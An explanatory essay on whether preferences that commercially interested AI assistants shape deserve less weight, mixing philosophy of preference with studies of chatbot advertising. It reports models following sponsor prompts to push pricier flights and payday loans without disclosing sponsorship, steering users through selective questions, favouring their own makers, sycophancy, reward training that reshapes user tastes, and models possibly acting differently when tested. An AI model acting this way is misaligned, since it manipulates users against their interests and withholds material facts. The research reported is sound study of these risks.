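# Commercial interest as a reason to discount preferences shaped by AI

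## What does it mean to discount a preference because of who shaped it?

To discount a preference is to give it less weight than it would otherwise get. People often come away from conversations with AI assistants wanting something they did not want before. Firms run most of these assistants, and some have a commercial interest in what users come to want, because they earn more if users want one thing rather than another. The dispute is over whether that interest is a reason to give the resulting preference less weight than it would get if a friend, or an adviser with nothing to gain, had prompted it. The dispute draws on older work in philosophy, economics and law about preferences that people acquire under pressure, from false beliefs or on biased advice.

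Suppose Mara needs a laptop for work and is leaning towards a cheap model. Then she hears that a more expensive one has a battery that lasts the whole working day and a keyboard that is easier on her wrists, and she comes to prefer it. The advice could come from (a) a friend who owns the laptop, (b) a product tester who gets a fixed fee whatever the verdict, (c) a shop assistant on commission, or (d) an AI assistant whose operator earns a commission on the sale. The laptop and the wording of the advice are the same in all four cases. Payments like the one in (d) are common. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a paper on searching databases whose owners have their own aims, points out that shopping websites charge sellers a referral fee, a considerable fraction of the price, and so profit more when users buy the expensive version of a product.

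Holding the words fixed is artificial, because someone with a stake in the sale usually has some choice over what to say and what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a test of simulated shopping agents, describes a platform that asks the user about the one attribute on which a favoured product excels. The user answers truthfully and the recommender follows her answer faithfully, yet the product is worse for her than another because the platform didn't ask about something she values more. How far real systems favour sponsors is an empirical question. Holding the words fixed is still useful because it shows that if version (d) deserves a discount and version (a) does not, the reason cannot be the laptop or the sentences Mara read.

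### Preferences, instrumental and basic

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not she acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and compares one item with another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024) argues instead that a preference is a judgement, and that it is "total" because it takes into account every consideration the person thinks relevant.

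Discounting makes more sense on Hausman's view, which treats a preference as a judgement. If Mara's preference were only the fact that she picks the more expensive laptop, there would be no judgement behind the choice for a commission to distort. But Hausman also calls this judgement "total", so it may already take the commission into account. If Mara knows about the commission, trusts the advice less because of it, and still ranks the laptop first, an outsider who discounts her preference further counts the commission twice.

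An instrumental preference rests on a belief about what an option will do for the person. Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, shows how a change of belief moves it. The utility of an option X is the average of the utilities of all the possible worlds in which X holds, weighted by how probable each is. When the person comes to accept a proposition A as true, the new utility of X is the old utility of X and A together:

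U′(X) = U(X ∩ A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the more expensive laptop is worth 80 to Mara if the battery lasts all day and 40 if it does not, and that the cheap one is worth 65. At first she thinks the all-day battery is 50% likely, so the more expensive laptop has an expected value of 60 and she prefers the cheap one. Advice that convinced her completely would raise that value to 80. Advice that raises her confidence only to 90% (which requires a slight generalisation of Jeffrey's formula) raises it to 76, and her ranking flips. What she cares about for its own sake has not changed. To discount this preference is to doubt a probability, and even a modest doubt can reverse the preference. If the commission leads her to cut the 90% to 60%, the laptop's expected value falls to 64 and she prefers the cheap one again.

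A basic preference, such as a taste, rests on no such belief. Mara might come to like the look of brushed metal for no further reason. Followers of David Hume hold that reason can criticise a preference only if that preference is inconsistent with others or depends on a false belief, and a taste for brushed metal may have neither fault. If they are right, anyone who wants to discount the taste because of the commission needs a ground other than error.

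George Stigler and Gary Becker would have seen little to worry about here. They argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and information, can explain fashion, addiction and the effects of marketing. On that view, Mara's new taste is really a new piece of information. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that models of this kind can represent every change of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology to distinguish immediate wants, instrumental goals, identities and values as separate layers, all of which can change through the use of technology. One chat about a laptop might change several of these if Mara also comes away thinking of herself as a person who buys good tools.

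### Less weight is not the same as overriding

A preference has normative authority to the extent that it gives other people, or the person herself, a reason to satisfy it. It is not obvious that a preference's history can affect this authority. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), the philosopher David Enoch thinks it is more plausible that history matters the more a preference is itself a response to reasons. He finds crude the simpler view that preferences are like itches, which give you a reason to scratch wherever they came from. On that simpler view, Mara's preference has the same authority in all four versions, so there is nothing to discount. Enoch adds that his own view raises a problem. Once preferences contain judgements about what is good, it is less clear why anyone should measure a person's well-being by her preferences and not by the goods directly.

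Other people have helped shape nearly all our preferences, as Richard Pettigrew notes in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a short essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. So the mere fact that another person or an AI system shaped a preference is not a reason to discount it, and something else in the preference's history must matter.

Pettigrew's essay also has an example of partial weight. A host offers a guest an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. Pettigrew thinks the guest would be wrong to take it, but perhaps less wrong than if the host had never offered it. Enoch gives two scales for cases where an injustice to a person has shaped her preference: how serious the injustice was, and how large a part it played compared with the preference's other causes. His argument does not cover sales commissions, which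 are hardly oppression, but the second scale still applies. If Mara had borrowed the laptop for a week before she heard the pitch, the pitch played a smaller part in her preference.

To discount a preference is to give it less weight without overriding it. Enoch separates the reason not to interfere with a person's choice from the reason to help it along, and a flaw in how the preference was formed more clearly weakens the reason to help. Mara might ask her brother to drive across the city to collect the laptop before a sale ends. If he believes she was persuaded to buy it mainly because of the commission, he has less reason to make the trip, but he still has no right to cancel her order.

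Discounting a person's preference may still affect her freedom, though. Enoch holds that when injustice has shaped a choice, the autonomy-based reason not to interfere with it weakens, "perhaps all the way to nonexistence". Other reasons not to interfere remain, such as that interventions are costly and often only partly work. So someone who wants to discount preferences because of a commission, but leave people's choices alone, needs to explain why the commission makes a preference count for less without also weakening the protection against interference.

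### Who does the discounting

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, lists several uses of preferences in ethics and politics. Preferences are used to measure how well a person's life is going, to help make decisions on behalf of a group, and to protect a person's choices from interference. He leaves open whether a preference that is unfit for one of these uses is unfit for the others. An economist who studies Mara's purchases, a machine that shops for her, and Mara herself use her preference for different purposes, and there is reason to think these purposes need different standards.

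Mara uses the discount to decide what to do. Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself like his brand's useless extras because liking them helps him sell them. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers how he came to like them and does not act on the liking. Mara could do the same on learning of the commission. Since the preference is hers, she takes nothing from anyone by discounting it, so she can be as strict as she likes. She can also skip the discount and try the keyboard. But she cannot discount the preference for a reason she doesn't know about. Enoch notes that someone who doesn't know about the flaw in a preference's history ought, as far as she can tell, to give the preference its usual role. Mara is in that position if the operator in version (d) doesn't disclose the commission.

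Suppose Mara tells a shopping agent, an AI system that can place orders, to buy whichever laptop she would like best. The agent has to predict her ranking, which changed last week. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with AI systems that learn from people whose moral judgements shift over time, separates "legitimate" changes, which a system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. According to the paper, telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change, and an agent often won't know it. Because the agent holds Mara's credit card, if it silently discounted her new preference she would simply receive a different laptop, which would be hard to tell from being overridden. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing,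 but it offers no formula. Until there is one, the sensible standard is for the agent to tell Mara about the commission and ask her, which needs far less proof than substituting another laptop. Version (d) adds a difficulty, because the agent may belong to the operator that gains if her preference counts in full.

An economist or a regulator uses the preference differently, to measure welfare. If satisfied wants count as welfare, Mara's purchase counts as a gain. Keyun Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to induce. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) applies a similar idea to the first theorem of welfare economics, which states that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off,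 by her own preferences, without making another worse off. In the paper, the classical theorem holds if every AI system is merely a tool and the other assumptions are met. A system that affects how preferences form is more than a tool, so the theorem then needs a further condition about autonomy.

The economist can use a coarser standard than the shopping agent because she works with totals. She can cut the estimated benefit of a million such purchases by a fifth without changing any order, and she needs to know only how well preferences with this origin serve people on average. That average would be a poor reason to tell Mara in particular that she has chosen badly. Philosophers speak of "laundering" preferences when they filter them before using them as a measure of welfare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that paternalism is hard to avoid if someone other than the person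 does the filtering. This concern is stronger when a regulator acts on the economist's estimate.

### The user, the system and the firm

In version (c), the shop assistant both does the talking and takes the commission. In version (d), the AI system produces the words and the operator gets the money. The example works even if the system doesn't want anything. Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the relation has three parties, the user, the AI and the developer, because the developer chooses how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and how hard it works to keep the user engaged, and can change all of this later. He takes from Gabriel and Keeling (2025) the idea of a distinct kind of misalignment in which AI systems advance the developer's interests at the user's expense.

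The firm's role is easy to overlook. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play down controversies about their own makers, quotes a published rule that an assistant must never steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Read literally, a system with no agenda could follow that rule and still steer Mara towards a choice that earns the operator a commission. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that no fiduciary duty currently binds conversational AI to put its users' benefit first.

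"The firm" may be more than one firm. One company trains the model, another writes its instructions and installs it in an online shop, and only the shop earns the commission. Lange holds that in such cases the duties fall on whoever has the relevant control, so a party that sets the training objectives answers for those, and a party that handles monitoring and revision answers for that. Whether to discount a preference depends on each party's stake as well as its control. If the company that trained the model earns the same whatever Mara buys, it is in roughly the same position as the tester in version (b), while the shop is in the position of the shop assistant. The laptop's manufacturer also gains from the sale, but if it had no influence over the advice, its gain is no evidence about the advice. If Mara ran the same model on her own computer, with no shop behind it, the commission would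 disappear, but any bias trained into the model would remain.

### Three different complaints

People who distrust preferences with a commercial origin may mean that the firm acted wrongly, that the preference is a poor guide to the person's good, or that the preference is not really the person's own. Writers often don't distinguish these claims, but any one of them can be true of Mara when the other two are false.

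A firm can wrong a user and still leave her with a sound preference. Suppose the operator hides its commission and instructs the system to bring up this laptop at every chance. Mara then tries four machines in a shop and finds that this one is the best for her work, for reasons she has checked herself. The operator has still treated her badly. Lange makes the general point that a developer can breach its obligations to users even when no user is harmed. A sponsored product can also be the best option, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* includes cases where it is.

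A preference can also be a poor guide when nobody is at fault. In this variant, the operator shows the commission on the screen, Mara takes it into account, and the advice is honest and based on the best battery tests available, but those tests are wrong. Mara has thought the matter through, and the preference is as much hers as any she has, but she prefers the wrong laptop. The friend in version (a) could have misled her in the same way.

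It is harder to find a case where the preference is not Mara's own but the firm did no wrong and the laptop is good for her. In one possible case, Mara agrees to let the assistant show her products, knows about the commission, and over some months develops a craving for a new laptop. She had resolved to repair what she owns and buy little, and she wishes the craving would go away. Based on Harry Frankfurt's work on desires that a person wants not to have, the craving would be classed as alien to her. Yet the firm kept to its terms, and the new keyboard would spare her wrists. One may reply that a purchase against her resolution cannot be good for her. The case works only if her good includes things like healthy wrists and does not consist entirely in living by her commitments.

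Enoch connects two of the complaints. He argues that a preference can fail to be fully a person's own because an injustice to her shaped it, even if she endorses it wholeheartedly. But he doesn't think every injustice in a preference's history has this effect. If a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it, that love is his own. Pettigrew goes further with the example of a gay man who values self-reliance, joins an activist group only because he cannot fight persecution alone, and in time comes to prefer acting together. Oppression shaped that preference quite directly, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to say that choices based on it are less than autonomous.

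His later essay on the Blog of the APA suggests that the answer depends on how much room the process left for the person to make up her own mind. Long contact with the thing itself leaves plenty of room, while information that all points one way, with no access to alternatives, leaves little. A truthful assistant could fail this test. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes answers that are accurate, balanced and unbiased but still steer the user towards whatever the seller has paid for. It treats this steering as a threat to the user's autonomy, separate from any distortion of the facts.

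The complaints also call for different remedies. If the operator hid a commission, Mara has a grievance against it and perhaps a claim to an apology or a refund, but the hidden commission alone is not a reason for her to want a different laptop.

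## Do a firm's revenue goals change what its AI system recommends?

In the example of Mara's laptop, the advice stayed the same whoever gave it. A firm that earns money when she buys can usually change the advice or what surrounds it. It can place a labelled advertisement beside the answer, instruct the system to favour a product, or have the system ask questions that make a sponsored product look best. A system may also describe its own maker too favourably, and a firm that trains its system on users' ratings or return visits may end up with one that changes what users want. There is good evidence that some of these influences can change what systems recommend, but much less evidence that they change what people later prefer.

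*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines the effect to look for. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π something the firm does for commercial reasons. Commercial influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the system recommends x when the firm intervenes, and the second is the probability when it doesn't. If an assistant would recommend the expensive laptop to 50 in 100 people like Mara with a commission, and to 30 in 100 without one, the influence is 20 percentage points. A researcher who writes the system's instructions can measure both terms. Someone studying a deployed product can usually measure only the first, because the firm doesn't offer a version without the commercial interest.

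### Labelled advertisements beside the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States who use the free tier or the $8-a-month Go subscription. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, the ads are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads, so someone who asks for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The company keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

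OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annualised $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries. OpenAI estimates that advertising revenue could reach up to $25 billion by 2029, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *Пускат реклами в ChatGPT, 95% от потребителите не носят приходи*.

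The format of ChatGPT's ads is also changing. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with product images and showed an example that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes a test of ads shown during the processing time between prompts. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions for ad space.

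In such an auction, advertisers bid for views or clicks, and the system weights each bid by how relevant the advertisement is to the conversation. If the user is asking about laptops, a laptop maker can beat a higher bid from a phone maker. The winner pays a price based on the runner-up's bid. Relevance helps the user as well as the firm, and Mara might be glad to learn of a model she hadn't heard of.

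OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported before the launch. Even if this is true, Mara's preference may still change, because she also reads the advertisement. But the label shows her which words someone paid for, so she can discount those and trust the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction in 2025, when he said that letting advertisers pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic".

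OpenAI's claim that advertisers don't influence answers is hard to check from outside. An auditor would need to put the same questions to the same model with advertising switched on and off, for users with matching chat histories. Comparing free with paid accounts is a poor substitute, since the paid ones may run different models. The claim also doesn't rule out letting conversations drift towards shopping, where the firm can show ads, without favouring any brand. A firm that earns money from ads has a reason to do this, though nothing published suggests that OpenAI does.

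Other firms have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising* collected their official descriptions as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Commercial feature | What the firm says about it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below answers for free and Go users | They do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | A short text explains the link to the conversation |
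| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Google's existing advertising auctions select them |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats may also personalise advertisements elsewhere on Meta's platforms | No disclosure of paid placement in the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
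| Claude | None | It will remain free of advertisements |

At that date, no firm had disclosed an open auction for sponsored wording inside a chatbot's answers, though researchers have designed several such auctions. According to the same paper, users often do not notice advertisements in a chatbot's reply.

### Instructions to favour a product

A firm can also write its commercial interest into the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, which users don't normally see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond by having 23 models from seven families act as flight-booking assistants. In the system prompt, they told each model that the site had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines and asked it to prioritise them. They worded the request as a suggestion, so a model could recommend another airline without disobeying.

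A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose a cheap one on an unsponsored airline or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test, gives the fares as $500 to $700 and $1,200 to $1,500, with comparable schedules, so the sponsored flight often cost more than twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial to keep brand preferences from affecting the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

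Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Because the same instruction had such different effects, a user who knew only that the site earned a commission would not know how often its model recommended the expensive flight.

The rates also depended on how rich the user seemed. The requests included details, such as an occupation, from which a model could guess the user's income. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently well-off users 64.1% of the time and to apparently poor ones 48.6% of the time. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning before answering tended to widen the gap, mostly by raising the rate for richer users. Some of this gap could be defended on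 the grounds that an extra $700 hurts a rich traveller less, though she too gets nothing for the money.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the commission rate outright, and fitted the results to an equation:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term α is a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to how much the extra cost matters to the user, and γ its sensitivity to how much the company earns. With invented fares of $600 and $1,300, the extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of a user who has $5,000 and 0.35% of the wealth of one who has $200,000.

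Most models responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. When Maier and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The models seem to have followed a request to favour certain airlines largely regardless of how much money was at stake. The size of a commission is therefore a poor predictor of how much a given prompt will change the advice, although a firm with more to gain has more reason to write a stronger prompt.

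In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and failed to give the price about 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A traveller could check every fact in such an answer and still not learn about the sponsorship, which would lead her to trust the answer less.

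The most serious result concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of replies, while the other nine models tested did so in more than 60%. Claude's results show that a model could follow its instructions and still conclude that such a loan would not benefit the user.

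Maier and colleagues repeated these tests on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for users who seemed richer. The payday lenders came up in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. These payday counts may be too high, because the researchers searched for keywords such as "payday loan", which would also catch a warning against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish a figure that low.

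The exact percentages for flights also depend on the judge, which in both studies was a language model. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies to three different judges, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% and 71%. An early version of their setup gave 4.7% because the judge ran out of room before it reached a verdict. All three judges found that the models often recommended the sponsored flight, so that finding is solid, but a difference of ten points between two studies may mean very little.

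Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their message. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table also lowered the rate in the open models to 2.4%. The price rule may therefore explain most of the drop, and the table's separate effect is unknown because nobody tested it alone.

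Such a rule is easy to state for flights that differ mainly in price. Mara would find it harder, because she also cares about battery life and her wrists, and may not know in advance how to weigh these against cost. She would also need to suspect bias before she thought to ask. Telling a model to ignore its sponsors, which requires no rule about price, still reduced the rate to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent adviser worked less well and left the rate at 20.1%.

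*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) offers some evidence in the other direction, suggesting that the assistant tended to advise cautiously rather than push a sale. Tannenbaum searched old ChatGPT-family conversations for requests for help choosing or buying something, and examined the first replies to 279 of them. About 23% contained a phrase that recommended something, and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a narrower set of 56 requests from people who clearly meant to buy, 43% of replies made a recommendation and 57% contained a qualification such as "it depends".

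But this is weak evidence about commercial influence. A reply can steer someone towards a product without using any of the phrases on Tannenbaum's list. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, so they show how the assistant behaved when no sponsor was paying. Tannenbaum also has an interest in the result, since his company has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent that stands to gain if general assistants are bad at selling.

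His own small experiment fits what Wu and colleagues found. He gave one model five invented shopping situations, with instructions either to assist or to sell. It proposed a concrete next step, such as an order or a trial, in all five cases when told to sell and in two when told to assist. It made a clear and correct choice of product in three of the five cases under both instructions. In one case the buyer said that he might outgrow an office after six months, and the model, when told to sell, steered him to a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. Five cases prove little about averages, but the office case shows how an instruction can change a recommendation while the buyer's needs stay the same.

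All these experiments create the conflict of interest by writing it into a prompt. They show how models behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but not how many operators do this. If OpenAI's account of its advertising is correct, ChatGPT's instructions contain no such request. Newer models are also now on the market than any that Wu and colleagues tested. Their travellers were scripts, so the results show only what models recommend, and a real traveller might have rejected the expensive flight and booked the cheaper one.

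### Questions chosen to suit the sponsor

An assistant can steer someone through the questions it asks, before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses a worked example to show why this is hard to detect. Two people want headphones. Product A costs 103 and scores 9 for one feature (call it sound quality), 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Product B costs 114 and scores 4 for sound, 10 for comfort and 6 for battery life. The first person gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. The second gives comfort 68% and sound 22%.

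The assistant asks each of them whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both truthfully answer comfort, and the recommender picks B. The paper rates each product for each person by adding up the weighted scores and subtracting a small penalty for the higher price. B is clearly better for the second person, at 0.801 against 0.530. A is better for the first, at 0.760 against 0.525, but the assistant never asked her about sound. The two conversations are word-for-word identical, so a reader could not tell which person had received bad advice.

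The main experiment used 40 simulated cases. A language model chose the question, and a separate recommender, which had no information about sponsors, chose the product. With neutral questions, the sponsored product won in 40% of cases. The figure was the same when the instructions said the platform would benefit from one product but told the model to remain helpful. In 39 of those 40 cases, the model still asked about both features that separated the products. When the instructions told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product won in 70% of cases, and the simulated user ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

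The mild instruction had no effect, whereas a mild suggestion was enough for most models in Wu and colleagues' tests. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that a model can favour an airline directly but needs a plan to favour a product through a question, and the mild instruction didn't supply one. The simulation shows that a platform could deliberately bias advice in this way, but it is unknown whether any shopping platform does.

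The result also weakens an obvious safeguard, which is to check recommendations against what the user said. A second language model judged 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's statements, even though five of the recommendations left the user noticeably worse off. The same model did catch the problem when asked whether the conversation had covered the important trade-offs. So an auditor needs to look at what the assistant failed to ask, which requires knowing what else the shop had to offer.

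### Favourable treatment of the system's own maker

An AI system can serve its maker's interests even without a paying advertiser or an instruction in its prompt. *Corporate Loyalty* tested 21 models from seven companies for this. The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked the models about them in 25 ways, such as whether the story was accurate or how the user should change her dealings with the company. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was to the company. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

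The study adjusted for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was, then measured any remaining favouritism toward the model's own maker. Without these adjustments, Grok could appear to favour its maker, xAI, just because it treats every company gently or because the stories about xAI happened to be milder. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model defends its maker completely and condemns every other company completely.

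xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The study found no clear favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. These figures look small, but no usable model would come anywhere near 1, and a slight tilt repeated over millions of conversations may matter. It would also be almost impossible to notice in a single conversation.

Some of the questions bear directly on revenue. In one example, a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem asked how she should change her dealings with the company. Claude Opus 4.7 advised her to keep her subscription. The researchers picked this reply because it was unusually favourable to Anthropic, and the advice may have been sound. But a user who follows advice like this keeps paying the company whose system gave it.

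The cause of the favouritism is unknown. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the favouritism by accident, for instance by training on documents written by its own staff. The paper also considers whether favouritism could develop without anyone's choices predictably leading to it. Only deliberate training would show that a company was intentionally serving its commercial interest. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. That could be real progress, but the newest models may also be better at recognising a test and behave differently when they do.

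The researchers didn't write the conflict of interest into a prompt, so this study is better evidence than Wu and colleagues' experiments of how the makers' own models behave. But it covers a narrow kind of preference, and a model that describes its maker's scandals gently may still recommend laptops without bias.

### Training on satisfaction and retention

In the last channel, a firm trains its system on some measure of success, such as users' ratings or subscription renewals, and the system learns to do whatever raises that measure. This requires no sponsor or favoured product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) explains why this can lead a system to change what people want. Standard training methods assume that a user's preferences stay fixed. If they don't, a system can earn a higher score either by giving people more of what they want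 or by making them want what it can easily give.

As an invented example, suppose Mara talks to an assistant once a week for ten weeks and rates each conversation out of 10. She wants to repair her old equipment. If the assistant helps with the repairs, which are fiddly, she gives it a 6 every week, for a total of 60. If it talks about new gadgets instead, she is annoyed and gives it a 4 in each of the first two weeks. By the third week she has developed a taste for gadgets, and she gives it a 9 every week from then on, for a total of 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80.

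A training process that adds up the ratings will favour the gadget talk, even if nobody at the firm intended it. The process varies the system's behaviour and makes the variations that lead to higher totals more likely. It can do this without any record of Mara's preferences or any representation of how they changed. Her later ratings are sincere, because by then she enjoys the conversations.

The trouble appears when the same ten weeks are scored by what she wanted at the start. If the old Mara would have given each of the later gadget conversations a 3, the total is 2 × 4 + 8 × 3 = 32, far below the 60 for helping with repairs. The ordinary total uses a changing yardstick, which can be written as

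R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ₁₀, a₁₀)

where aₜ is what the assistant does in week t, θₜ is what Mara wants that week, and R is her rating. The assistant's action in one week can affect θ in the next. Training that treats θ as fixed overlooks this, and so rewards the influence without anyone having decided that it should.

Training on shorter periods is a partial remedy. After three weeks the repair conversations have earned 18 points and the gadget conversations 17, so a system scored over three weeks gains nothing by changing Mara's tastes. After four weeks the repair conversations have earned 24 and the gadget conversations 26, so changing her tastes raises the score. But a business that cares about yearly renewals has reason to score over much longer periods. Another remedy is to score everything by Mara's initial preferences, but this would also penalise an assistant that helped her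 discover a love of opera. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for and found that each either allowed some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be much use.

Their mathematical argument shows what training can reward under certain assumptions. Whether this happens in practice depends on what a firm measures, over how long, and whether the system's behaviour can change people's tastes. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI said in January 2026 that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If so, one strong incentive of this kind is absent, but a firm that ignores time spent can still train on ratings, and a user whose wants have shifted may give high ratings in short conversations.

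Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them because training rewarded approval, has a related cause but can occur without any change in the user's preferences. When a person compares an answer that praises her plan with one that points out its flaw, she often prefers the praise. Training on many such judgements produces a model that agrees too readily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found this tendency in five assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

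A charity that trained its assistant on users' approval would face the same problem with sycophancy, even if the assistant was free and carried no advertisements. If Mara seems keen on the expensive laptop and a sycophantic assistant therefore calls it a brilliant idea, her firmer preference is suspect, but the firm's revenue need not be the reason. A commercial interest can make the firm less eager to fix the fault, because removing the flattery costs money if flattered users stay longer or renew more often.

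There is little direct evidence that any of this has lastingly changed people's preferences in a deployed product. *Generative AI Advertising* calls the evidence on the deeper forms of commercial influence fragmentary, and most of it shows only that an effect is possible. In one experiment, a chatbot persuaded human shoppers to choose sponsored books, but one choice in one session is weak evidence of what those people wanted a month later.

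The largest field result comes from a company with a product to sell. Tannenbaum describes his own earlier trial of Javo, an agent the company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations and tested on 100 websites. In the trial, 21.6% more visitors bought something with Javo than with a general model that had the same tools and interface. If the figure holds up, commercial training can change what real people buy. The trial doesn't show whether visitors came to want different things or Javo made it easier to buy what they already wanted.

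To tell these apart, someone would have to randomly assign users to assistants with and without a commercial goal, then ask them months later what they prefer and why. The firms that run the assistants are best placed to do this. OpenAI is expanding its tools for measuring the effect of advertisements, but it built them for advertisers, who mainly want to know whether an advertisement led to a sale.

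## Does the influencer's interest make a preference less likely to serve the person?

Mara can reason about her current preference without long-term evidence on how commercial assistants change preferences, because she knows something about the advice behind it. If the operator earns a commission on the expensive laptop, the assistant might have recommended it whether or not it suited her, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that it does.

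The argument from unreliability turns this thought into a reason for discounting:

1. Mara prefers the expensive laptop because she believes it suits her, and she believes this because the assistant recommended it.
2. The recommendation supports her belief only so far as the assistant would have been less likely to make it had the laptop been bad for her.
3. A stake in the sale weakens this dependence, because it gives the operator a reason to promote the laptop in either case.
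4. So a recommendation from an interested influencer supports her belief less than the same words from a disinterested one.
5. So her preference is less likely to serve her than it would be if it rested on disinterested advice, and it deserves less weight as a guide to her good.

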